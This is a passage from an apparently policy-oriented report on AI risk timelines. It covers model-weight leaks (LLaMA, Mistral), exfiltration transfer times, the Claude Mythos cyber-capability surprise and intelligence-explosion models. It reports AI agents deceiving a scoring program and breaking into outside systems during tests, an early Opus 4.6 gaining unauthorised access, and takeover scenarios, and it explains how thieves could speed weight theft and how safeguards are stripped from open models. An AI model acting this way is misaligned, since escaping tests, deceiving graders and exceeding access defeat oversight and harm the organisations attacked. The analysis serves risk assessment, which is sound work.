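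Such a population would escape most of the limits in this section. The agents would not have to find customers or vulnerable servers, because the company would pay for the chips and electricity. It would also keep developing better models that might join them. But the company could still switch everything off once it found out what they were doing. The later steps in Cotra's scenario would also take longer, because they depend on the company, and then governments and armies, handing more and more work to the agents.

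Some readers took the six months as a date for the takeover itself and objected that none of the obvious ways to seize power would be available so soon. Cotra then expanded her explanation, and the six months are best read as applying only to the first step. Another objection is that the July agents were trying very hard to pass a test, so their messages and deception don't show a wish to survive or spread. Cotra concedes that the agents made little effort to stay hidden or plan for the long term, but she thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scoring program.

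Critics also blame OpenAI's security, because the agents could not have reached Hugging Face from computers with no outside connection. Isolating computers this way would work for a dangerous test, but it is much harder to do with the agents that write a company's software every day, which need access to its systems to be useful.

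## The LLaMA leak and the spread of stolen model weights

A model can also leave its developer's control because a person copies it. In March 2023, someone published the weights of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Meta could not get the copies back. The case shows how quickly weights spread once they are public, but it is weaker evidence about theft by a government, which would have good reasons not to publish them.

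### From Meta's release to a laptop

*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to apply for access and accept a non-commercial licence. A week later the weights were on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook's powerful large language model leaks online* describes this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

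| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta opens applications for access to LLaMA |
| 3 March | A download link appears on 4chan |
| 4 March | A user reports running the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters |
| Mid-March | The programmer Simon Willison runs the 13-billion version on a laptop |
| 13 March | Stanford researchers present Alpaca, a retrained version that cost them under $600 |
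| 6 June | Two US senators write to Meta about the leak |

The user whose 4 March post appears in gHacks' *Brace for impact* needed about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory to run LLaMA, roughly what the best gaming cards had at the time. Someone else fitted the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, onto a single A100 chip.

Alpaca made the leaked weights more useful. LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The Stanford team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers, then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on them. They published the examples and the training code, so anyone with the leaked weights could train them to follow instructions too.

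### Why Meta could not remove the copies

Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. These work when a website stores the file, but the link on 4chan led to a torrent, in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to each other. No company stored the whole file, so Meta had nobody to send a request to. Users also submitted torrent links to LLaMA's own GitHub project as proposed improvements.

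Analytics India Magazine reported that the torrent still worked several days later. The leaker had also left a personal identifier in the files, which Meta could have used to find out who was responsible. Identifying the leaker might have discouraged future leaks but would not have removed the existing copies.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta 95 days after the leak. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Hawley's office, they criticise Meta's checks on applicants as apparently minimal. By then the letter could influence only how Meta released its next model.

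### A second leak through a customer

At the end of January 2024, an unknown model called Miqu-1-70B appeared online. It did so well in tests that users suspected it came from Mistral, a French AI company. On one benchmark, it beat every language model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the suspicion. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The employee had leaked an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, LLaMA's successor. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that, like LLaMA's identifier, could help trace the leak but could not stop people from using the model.

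Both leaks began with people outside Meta and Mistral who had permission to hold the weights, so better defences on the companies' own networks would not have prevented either leak.

### How long it takes to copy the weights out

A thief who does break in has to move a very large file without being noticed. The minimum time depends on the size of the weights and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

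A byte is 8 bits, so one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Transferring it takes 8,000 seconds (2.2 hours) at one gigabit per second and 800,000 seconds (more than nine days) at 10 megabits per second.

| Size of the weights | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 gigabytes (largest LLaMA, two bytes per parameter) | 17 minutes | 2.9 hours | 29 hours |
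| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |

A developer can therefore gain time by limiting how much data leaves the computers that store the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes such limits, which the company introduced in May 2025 along with stricter rules for its more capable models. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic, which also sets off an alarm. Anthropic expected to eventually be able to set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights out undetected.

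How long a transfer limit must delay a thief depends on how quickly the developer detects the theft. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could take one terabyte in slightly less time than that, but a thief taking five terabytes would still be more than a month from finishing when the developer noticed. A developer that watches for large transfers should notice sooner than a typical company.

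Thieves can shorten the transfer by quantising the model, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a terabyte to 250 gigabytes and cuts the transfer from nine days to a little over two, though it makes the model somewhat worse. The leaked Mistral model was a quantised copy, and it still did well in tests. But the thief would have to quantise the model on the developer's computers before sending anything, which gives the developer another chance to detect the theft.

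Limits on traffic do not stop an employee who walks out with a disk or a partner who already has a copy. Anthropic also requires a second person's approval for certain sensitive actions and controls which software its staff can install. It designed these protections against non-state attackers, not against states, which have the most money and patience.

### When nobody can recall the copies

Leaked weights become impossible to recall when too many people hold copies, because one remaining copy is enough to start the spread again. Suppose a developer had a 99% chance of persuading or forcing any one holder to delete the weights, which is far better than Meta could have hoped for. With ten independent holders, the chance that all of them delete their copies is 90%. It falls to 37% with 100 holders and to about one in 23,000 with 1,000.

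A leak of model weights can become irreversible within hours of publication. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, downloading the largest LLaMA takes about three hours, and everyone who finishes can supply others. The first user known to have run the model did so within about a day of the link appearing on 4chan. Meta could probably no longer reverse the leak by the time its lawyers could send many takedown requests.

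Takedowns face the same problem today. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at the security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 versions of open-weight models with the safeguards removed, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. They also found 8,164 compressed copies that were easier to run. Deleting an original therefore does little. One account with 936 compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but other copies survive elsewhere.

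Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, so acting against a few distributors would affect more of the supply than pursuing the many people who make the originals. This would make the models harder to find, but it would not remove the copies already on people's computers.

Unlike a public leak, a theft by a state may never put the weights in anybody else's hands. If an intelligence service holds the only stolen copy on its own computers, it would want to keep its advantage and hide how it got in. The developer cannot stop the service from using the model, but governments can still try to keep the weights from spreading further, by negotiating or by threatening consequences if they do. Governments could spend months or years on this and still have a chance to contain the theft.

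A promise to delete the copy would give little assurance, because the other side could not verify the deletion. The service could also lose the weights to a leaker or a second thief. The time left for containment is therefore unknown and could end at any moment, after which the weights would spread as LLaMA's did.

### How soon misuse follows

The first publicly known misuse of LLaMA was fairly minor. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, built a chatbot on the 13-billion-parameter version, and users got it to write hate speech. He said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so this misuse did not depend on the leak. In 2023, the model could not do much that was seriously dangerous.

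Openly released models are better evidence of what would follow a leak today, because anyone can download them, just as they could a leaked model. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but others can undo this by altering the weights or training them further. Until late 2025 that took some expertise. Then a free tool automated the work, and the number of new models without safeguards rose from about 89 a month to 338. One account produced versions without safeguards for 72 model families in 79 days. A popular new model is therefore unlikely to keep its safeguards for long.

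Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used these models and classed 411 of them as openly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The number of new programs grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up around the time the models became easy to install, months before the tool for removing safeguards appeared. For this kind of misuse, convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of models.

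These figures count programs, which may have few users or none. An AI model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier cybercrime study by Lin, Li and colleagues, identified about 11,000 models without safeguards, so the supply is large.

The delay before serious misuse is much harder to measure. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that developers cannot easily see what people do with models on their own hardware. The first evidence of misuse may be an attack, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. A long gap between a release and the first documented case could mean that criminals took a long time to misuse the model, or that they misused it earlier and avoided detection.

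Hardware slows some of them down. People who remove safeguards concentrate on small models. Those with three to eight billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary gaming computer, account for 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs data. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, which requires at least 13 H100 chips to hold. In practice that means two eight-chip servers, which cost about $1,000–1,500 a day.

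That price rules out most hobbyists but not organised criminals, who may not pay it themselves. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes gangs that use stolen access to run AI models at other companies' expense. Investigators at the security company Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day.

### Reported thefts in 2025 and 2026

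No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a complete frontier model. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since a successful spy would keep quiet and the victim might not know. Criminals and rivals have come close to stealing one in several ways.

The clearest reported loss of weights came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered an intrusion on 6 October. In its first notice, on 9 October, the company reported no sign that model data had leaked, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). A second break-in followed on 23–24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines.

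On 9 November, Fireworks announced that the stolen material included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited number of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) connects this loss with the first intrusion. If that is right, 34 days passed between Fireworks discovering the break-in and the public learning that thieves had reached models. Nothing suggests that these unfinished models were near the frontier. But the delay is a problem for any rule that requires a developer to raise the alarm as soon as weights are stolen, because such a rule, like a legal deadline for reporting, takes effect only when the developer knows what is missing.

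The thieves seem to have been after access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that one of these keys, which belonged to the programming company Cursor, led the attacker to data containing more passwords. On 29 October, about three weeks after the first intrusion, the attacker used one of those passwords to put a tampered program on Cursor's marketplace, where up to 5,000 users may have received it.

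Thieves began using other stolen keys sooner. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two cases that the security company Wiz traced during the same wave of attacks. Somebody tested each key within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use began after four days in one case and seven in the other. In the first case, the thieves made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, until the victim fixed the problem. The victim could end the misuse because a stolen key stops working when its owner cancels it, but a developer has no way to cancel a stolen copy of a model's weights.

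In late July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron showed how an outsider might get closer to a frontier developer. They used Claude to find a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum and got into some users' ChatGPT accounts, including those of OpenAI employees whose accounts were connected to internal email. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that it took them less than three days. One of them estimated that, working alone without AI, he would have needed two to three months. They wanted to help OpenAI fix its security and did not reach any weights. An employee's email is a good starting point for a thief, but stealing a terabyte of protected files would still take several more steps.

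Rivals have also copied models' abilities without taking their weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns against several US developers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

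Senior US officials call distillation stealing, but it gives developers more time to react than a theft of weights does. The copier has to collect millions of answers from the developer's model and then train its own, and the developer can close the copier's accounts in the meantime. The quality of the resulting imitation is also uncertain. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its newer model, Kimi K3, came from distillation and how much from the company's own engineers.

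### How a stolen frontier model would differ from LLaMA

Almost anyone with a good computer could run LLaMA, but it could do little serious damage. A frontier model stolen in late 2026 could do much more damage, though fewer people would be able to run it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to get through AISI's hardest simulated network. A thief with servers ready might begin a real attack on the day the copy arrived.

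The developer's safeguards would hardly delay this. Filters that check requests and answers run on the developer's computers, so they would not come with the weights. The refusals trained into the model would come with them, but people routinely remove those from open models. The thief might lose more time getting the model to run. Meta had published the code for LLaMA, while a frontier developer keeps its software private and may have adapted the model to particular chips. This would probably delay a well-funded thief but not stop one.

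The theft would be especially valuable to a state short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer. Stolen weights would make training unnecessary. If each chip had the memory of an H100, 16,000 of them could hold about 250 copies of a five-terabyte model.

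A secret theft also helps only the thief, because defenders cannot use the stolen model. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a public letter that open-weight models strengthen defenders too. Hugging Face's use of such a model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents supports their argument.

But the thief's advantage does not last. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and in July 2026 AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. After that, a similar model may be free to download. So a thief who wants to use an ability others lack has a reason to act within months, and software makers have about as long to fix the flaws such a model could find.

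## Claude Mythos Preview and how capability surprises come to light

When an AI model finishes training, its developer may not yet have even a rough idea of what it can do. A capability surprise is the discovery that a model can do something dangerous that its developer or a government did not expect. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release publicly, largely because it was so good at breaking into software.

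### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Signs during training had already suggested that the model was very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before most staff could use a model. The reviewers wanted to be sure that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. They found no reason to stop, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

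The model's skill at attacking software became clear over the next few weeks. Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to find out whether hackers could misuse its models, tried it in February. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that the results staggered him. In early March he told some 700 security researchers in San Francisco that current models were better than he was at finding flaws. Two days later he advised his colleagues not to release Mythos yet, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*.

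| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version |
| Early March | Carlini warns security researchers and advises against release |
| 26 March | A leak reveals that the model exists |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and its partners; US officials warn bank chiefs |
| Later in April | AISI publishes its own test |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on frontier models |
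| 12 June | The US government bans foreign use of two successor models |
| 16 June | Chinese regulators and banks discuss the risk to finance |

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented the evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published on the day of the announcement. They had spent about a month giving the model programs and asking it to find security flaws. It found flaws unknown to the software's makers ("zero-days") in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Engineers with no security training asked for a working attack in the evening and had one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and the team attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

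Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. METR, government organisations and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested it before the announcement, but Anthropic has not published the dates of these tests. The public first heard of the model on 26 March, when a faulty setting exposed unpublished files, according to the newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 in *Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos Preview*.

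Outsiders could check only part of what Anthropic claimed. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes, short codes calculated from its unpublished files, which will let it prove later that it already had the findings. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

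In AISI's independent tests, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports that security experts agreed the abilities mattered but did not all accept the most alarming claims.

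### Washington

On the Tuesday of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The meeting was easier to arrange because many of the bankers were already in Washington. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television.

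A formal policy took eight weeks. Trump cancelled a first version of the executive order in May and signed a narrower one on 2 June. Tom's Hardware reports that the draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release, while the final order allows up to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

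- develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models"
- design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to such models before other partners get them

The order rules out compulsory licensing, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that it doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models. An arrangement like this could have worked for Mythos Preview only if Anthropic had recognised the danger quickly. A full 30-day review before 7 April would have had to start on 8 March, around the time of Carlini's warning.

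The government moved much faster on 12 June, ten days after the order. Anthropic had just released two configurations of a successor model, Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told the company to suspend foreign users' access. Anthropic complied by shutting off access for everyone, then sent Carlini to Washington to explain the safeguards and argue for the release.

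### Beijing

Chinese commentators responded within a day or two, and few doubted Anthropic's claims, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China worried about who had access to the model. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as everyone else, but no Chinese company belonged to Project Glasswing. Foreign companies could use the model to find and fix their flaws, while Chinese ones would have to search on their own and stay exposed for longer.

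The official response was slower, at least in public. Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos' threat to finance* (2026) reports that nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar on Mythos and financial risk on 16 June, 70 days after the announcement. Before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which relays that report, adds that the officials were drafting possible countermeasures in case Washington acted first, including sanctions and putting American AI companies on a restricted list.

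### Where a surprise can stay hidden

An ability exists as soon as training has produced it, but nobody knows about it until someone tests for it. Mythos Preview had been in internal use for about two weeks when Carlini advised against releasing it. The full gap between training and discovery was longer, but Anthropic has not said when it finished training the early version. Testers also have to look for the right thing. The 24-hour review in February examined how the model behaved towards Anthropic and did not reveal how well it could attack others.

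After testing, the developer decides when to tell anyone. Anthropic waited about a month after Carlini's warning, which gave it time to line up partners and start reporting flaws to software makers. Another case stayed hidden for much longer because the company had missed it. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system during a cyber test that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the incident in August, while collecting records for METR, and the company disclosed it on 9 September. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had not found it. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

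Even after a model is released, users may take a while to find out how to get the best from it. OpenAI released an updated version of its language model GPT-3 in March 2022. Two months later, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised the same model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

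Modern agents leave more room for such discoveries, because their results also depend on the software around them and on how much computing power someone pays for. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens (pieces of text a few letters long) for each simulated attack, and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed its suspicion about GPT-6 Astra before it had a firm result. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the critical level for cyber risk, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed the critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began giving the model to selected customers.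 The released version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, defines this level. Under the April 2025 version, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Mythos Preview arguably came close to the first condition in April. Anthropic had no equivalent threshold requiring it to hold the model back, and it says its decision to do so did not follow from its safety policy.

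OpenAI's approach gave outsiders more warning because a developer needs less evidence to say "cannot rule out" than "has reached", and can say it and tighten its controls while testing continues. By August, OpenAI also had less reason to keep quiet, since Mythos Preview had been public for four months and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

### Whether test scores had given warning

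Anthropic calculated whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in AI capabilities. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic built its own version with internal tests added. By this measure, the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which of three earlier models marked the start of the recent period. Anthropic concluded that the model appeared to be above the previous trend, though with very wide error bars. The calculation used only a small number of models, and few existing tests are hard enough to measure one this capable.

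Epoch's public index shows steadier growth. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found an acceleration but dated it to April 2024, two years before Mythos Preview. It put progress after that at about 15 points a year, and in September 2026 it reported 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's and Epoch's calculations could both be right, because Anthropic measured only its own models, while Epoch follows the best model from any company. A developer that catches up with or overtakes its rivals changes its own trend more than the industry's. AISI's judgement was somewhere in between, calling Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

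Neither index would have helped much in predicting the skill that worried Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues gave two models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and asked them to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. A success rate as low as Opus 4.6's gives forecasters almost no trend to extrapolate, and only a month earlier Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

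Steady progress can still produce a jump like this. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that what concerned them most was the model's ability to turn flaws into usable building blocks and then combine these into complete attacks. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. With a chance p of success at each step, the chance of completing the attack is p^10:

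| Chance of success per step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 35% |

The chance per step rises evenly down the table, but the chance of a complete attack rises almost sixtyfold. Anthropic's other results fit this pattern. When it ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but it achieved ten complete takeovers of a program while Opus 4.6 achieved none. Tracking the separate steps might have given warning of the surprise, which counting only finished attacks would not have done.

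Astra's result was easier to predict. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "high" cyber level, one below critical. Two months later, Mythos Preview showed that models could do much more. Anyone following the field could have expected a second developer to match it within the year, though the test scores did not indicate in which month.

### Time to prepare before anyone uses the ability

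News of a capability surprise comes suddenly, but the capability harms nobody until someone uses it. The announcement of 7 April damaged no computers, and software makers learned of the danger while they could still act, unlike database users whose systems Slammer had already infected. Officials had time to meet, and the main decision, whether to release the model, was still open. In terms of the four measures, the discovery does not start escalation, and onset has to be counted from the first use.

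That first use may come earlier than the developer intends. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, reported that unauthorised users had reached the restricted model, apparently by guessing its online location. The first use can also be a test. The model that broke into an outside system in January did so while Anthropic was testing its abilities, and OpenAI's agents also did so during a test in July. In both cases the developer learned of the harm only afterwards.

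The time to prepare also runs out when others build a similar model. OpenAI needed about a month. In May, its GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated company network as often as Mythos Preview had in April. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models take about four to seven months to catch up on cyber tasks.

| Closed model | Available from | Similar open-weight model, if the lag stays at four to seven months |
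|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, partners only | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, selected customers | January to April 2027 |

AISI's estimate of the lag covers cyber tasks in general, and the ability to build exploits could take longer to copy. Founder Park, a Chinese technology outlet that ChinaTalk translated, argued that the lag may grow when developers stop selling their best models, because rivals can no longer train on those models' answers or study how they solve problems.

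Even seven months leaves little time for repairs. Anthropic promised to publish the details behind its hashes within 135 days of reporting a flaw to the software's maker. For flaws reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest, about when the first comparable open-weight models could have appeared. But Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws and sent the worst to human reviewers before reporting them, which meant many makers learned of them only after 7 April. A repair also protects only those who install it, and Mythos Preview could turn known flaws that were not yet widely patched into working attacks.

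### When a rival reacts to the news

Announcing a new AI capability could lead to harm even if nobody has attacked anyone with the model, because a rival government may react to the news. It could suspect that the other country has been using the capability in secret for weeks, which would have been possible with Mythos Preview from late February. It might try to steal the model. If it has been saving up zero-days of its own, it may want to use them before Project Glasswing's partners find and fix the same flaws.

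China's known response partly supports this argument, but not the fast version of it. Months after the announcement, officials were still drafting options, all of them economic and to be used only if Washington moved first. Governments may have acted faster in secret. The alarm also did some good. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that Mythos caused significant concern among Chinese counterparts who work on AI risks and appears to have shifted the Trump administration's approach. They see signs that the two governments' views of the danger are converging, which would make an agreement easier to reach.

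The American government reacted most sharply, and it did so against an American company. Its 12 June ban took effect within days of the release and cut off every user of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including the defenders. A foreign government could not easily have told whether Washington acted out of caution or because it knew of something worse.

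## AI research that speeds itself up

Mythos Preview surprised its developer with one dangerous ability, but the most extreme claims about speed concern AI progress as a whole. In the scenario behind these claims, AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, which do the research even faster, until one developer gains a decisive lead within days or hours.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument leaves open how long the explosion would last, and later writers' estimates range from hours to decades.

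### The takeoff debate

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability a takeoff. It sorts takeoffs by length:

| Takeoff | Length | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Adapt their politics and try several approaches |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond, with little time for analysis or complicated agreements |
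| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing they had not prepared |

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely kind. In his account, the speed depends on the skilled effort put into improving the system, divided by the difficulty of the next improvement.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI could improve itself very quickly in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI could become superhuman within weeks or even hours by rewriting its own code. He assumed that a few deep insights separate weak systems from strong ones, so a small team could build a strong one alone.

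Hanson assumed that ability comes from many small innovations, spread across many companies that trade with and copy each other, so no team would leave the rest of the world behind. But he still thought the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, might one day double in a month or less.

In 2018, Christiano argued that AI progress would be more continuous. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at research, he reasoned, someone will have built one that is fairly good at it, and that AI will already have sped up progress. He made this view testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His argument assumes that many well-funded developers are trying every promising idea, so they won't all miss one that is cheap and decisive.

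Events have favoured Hanson and Christiano's view of who builds the strongest systems. The leading developers employ thousands of researchers, and OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network within about a month. Whether AI research can speed itself up without more people or chips is a separate question, which nobody could test in 2018.

### When each gain pays for the next

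Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, contrary to Good's view, automated research isn't enough for an explosion, because ideas get harder to find. Farming, drug development and computer hardware have all needed more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. Each gain in research ability therefore has to make the next gain come at least as fast, even though the next one is harder. Otherwise progress slows down, even if people do little of the research.

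*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this balance as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. The threshold for self-amplifying progress therefore does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a simple model to estimate the pace. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The model is:

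dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress extra labour brings. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

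Historical data from three fields of AI research give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because software improvements alone now double training efficiency about that often. In the second column below, λ is 0.62 and everything else is the same.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
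| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 13 months |
| Ninth doubling | About 16 days | 39 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 12.5 years |

After 17 months in the faster run, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the slower run, AI does all the research too, but the ninth doubling alone takes more than three years.

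It is not yet clear from the data which column is closer to the truth. The central estimates of r for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of them the 90% range extends below 1. Chips also became more plentiful in the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

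The faster run may also start too slowly. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. If this workforce made research ten times faster from the first day, all the times in the first column would shrink to a tenth, and the nine doublings would take less than two months.

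### What could slow the loop

Millions of automated researchers would still have to share the existing chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion.

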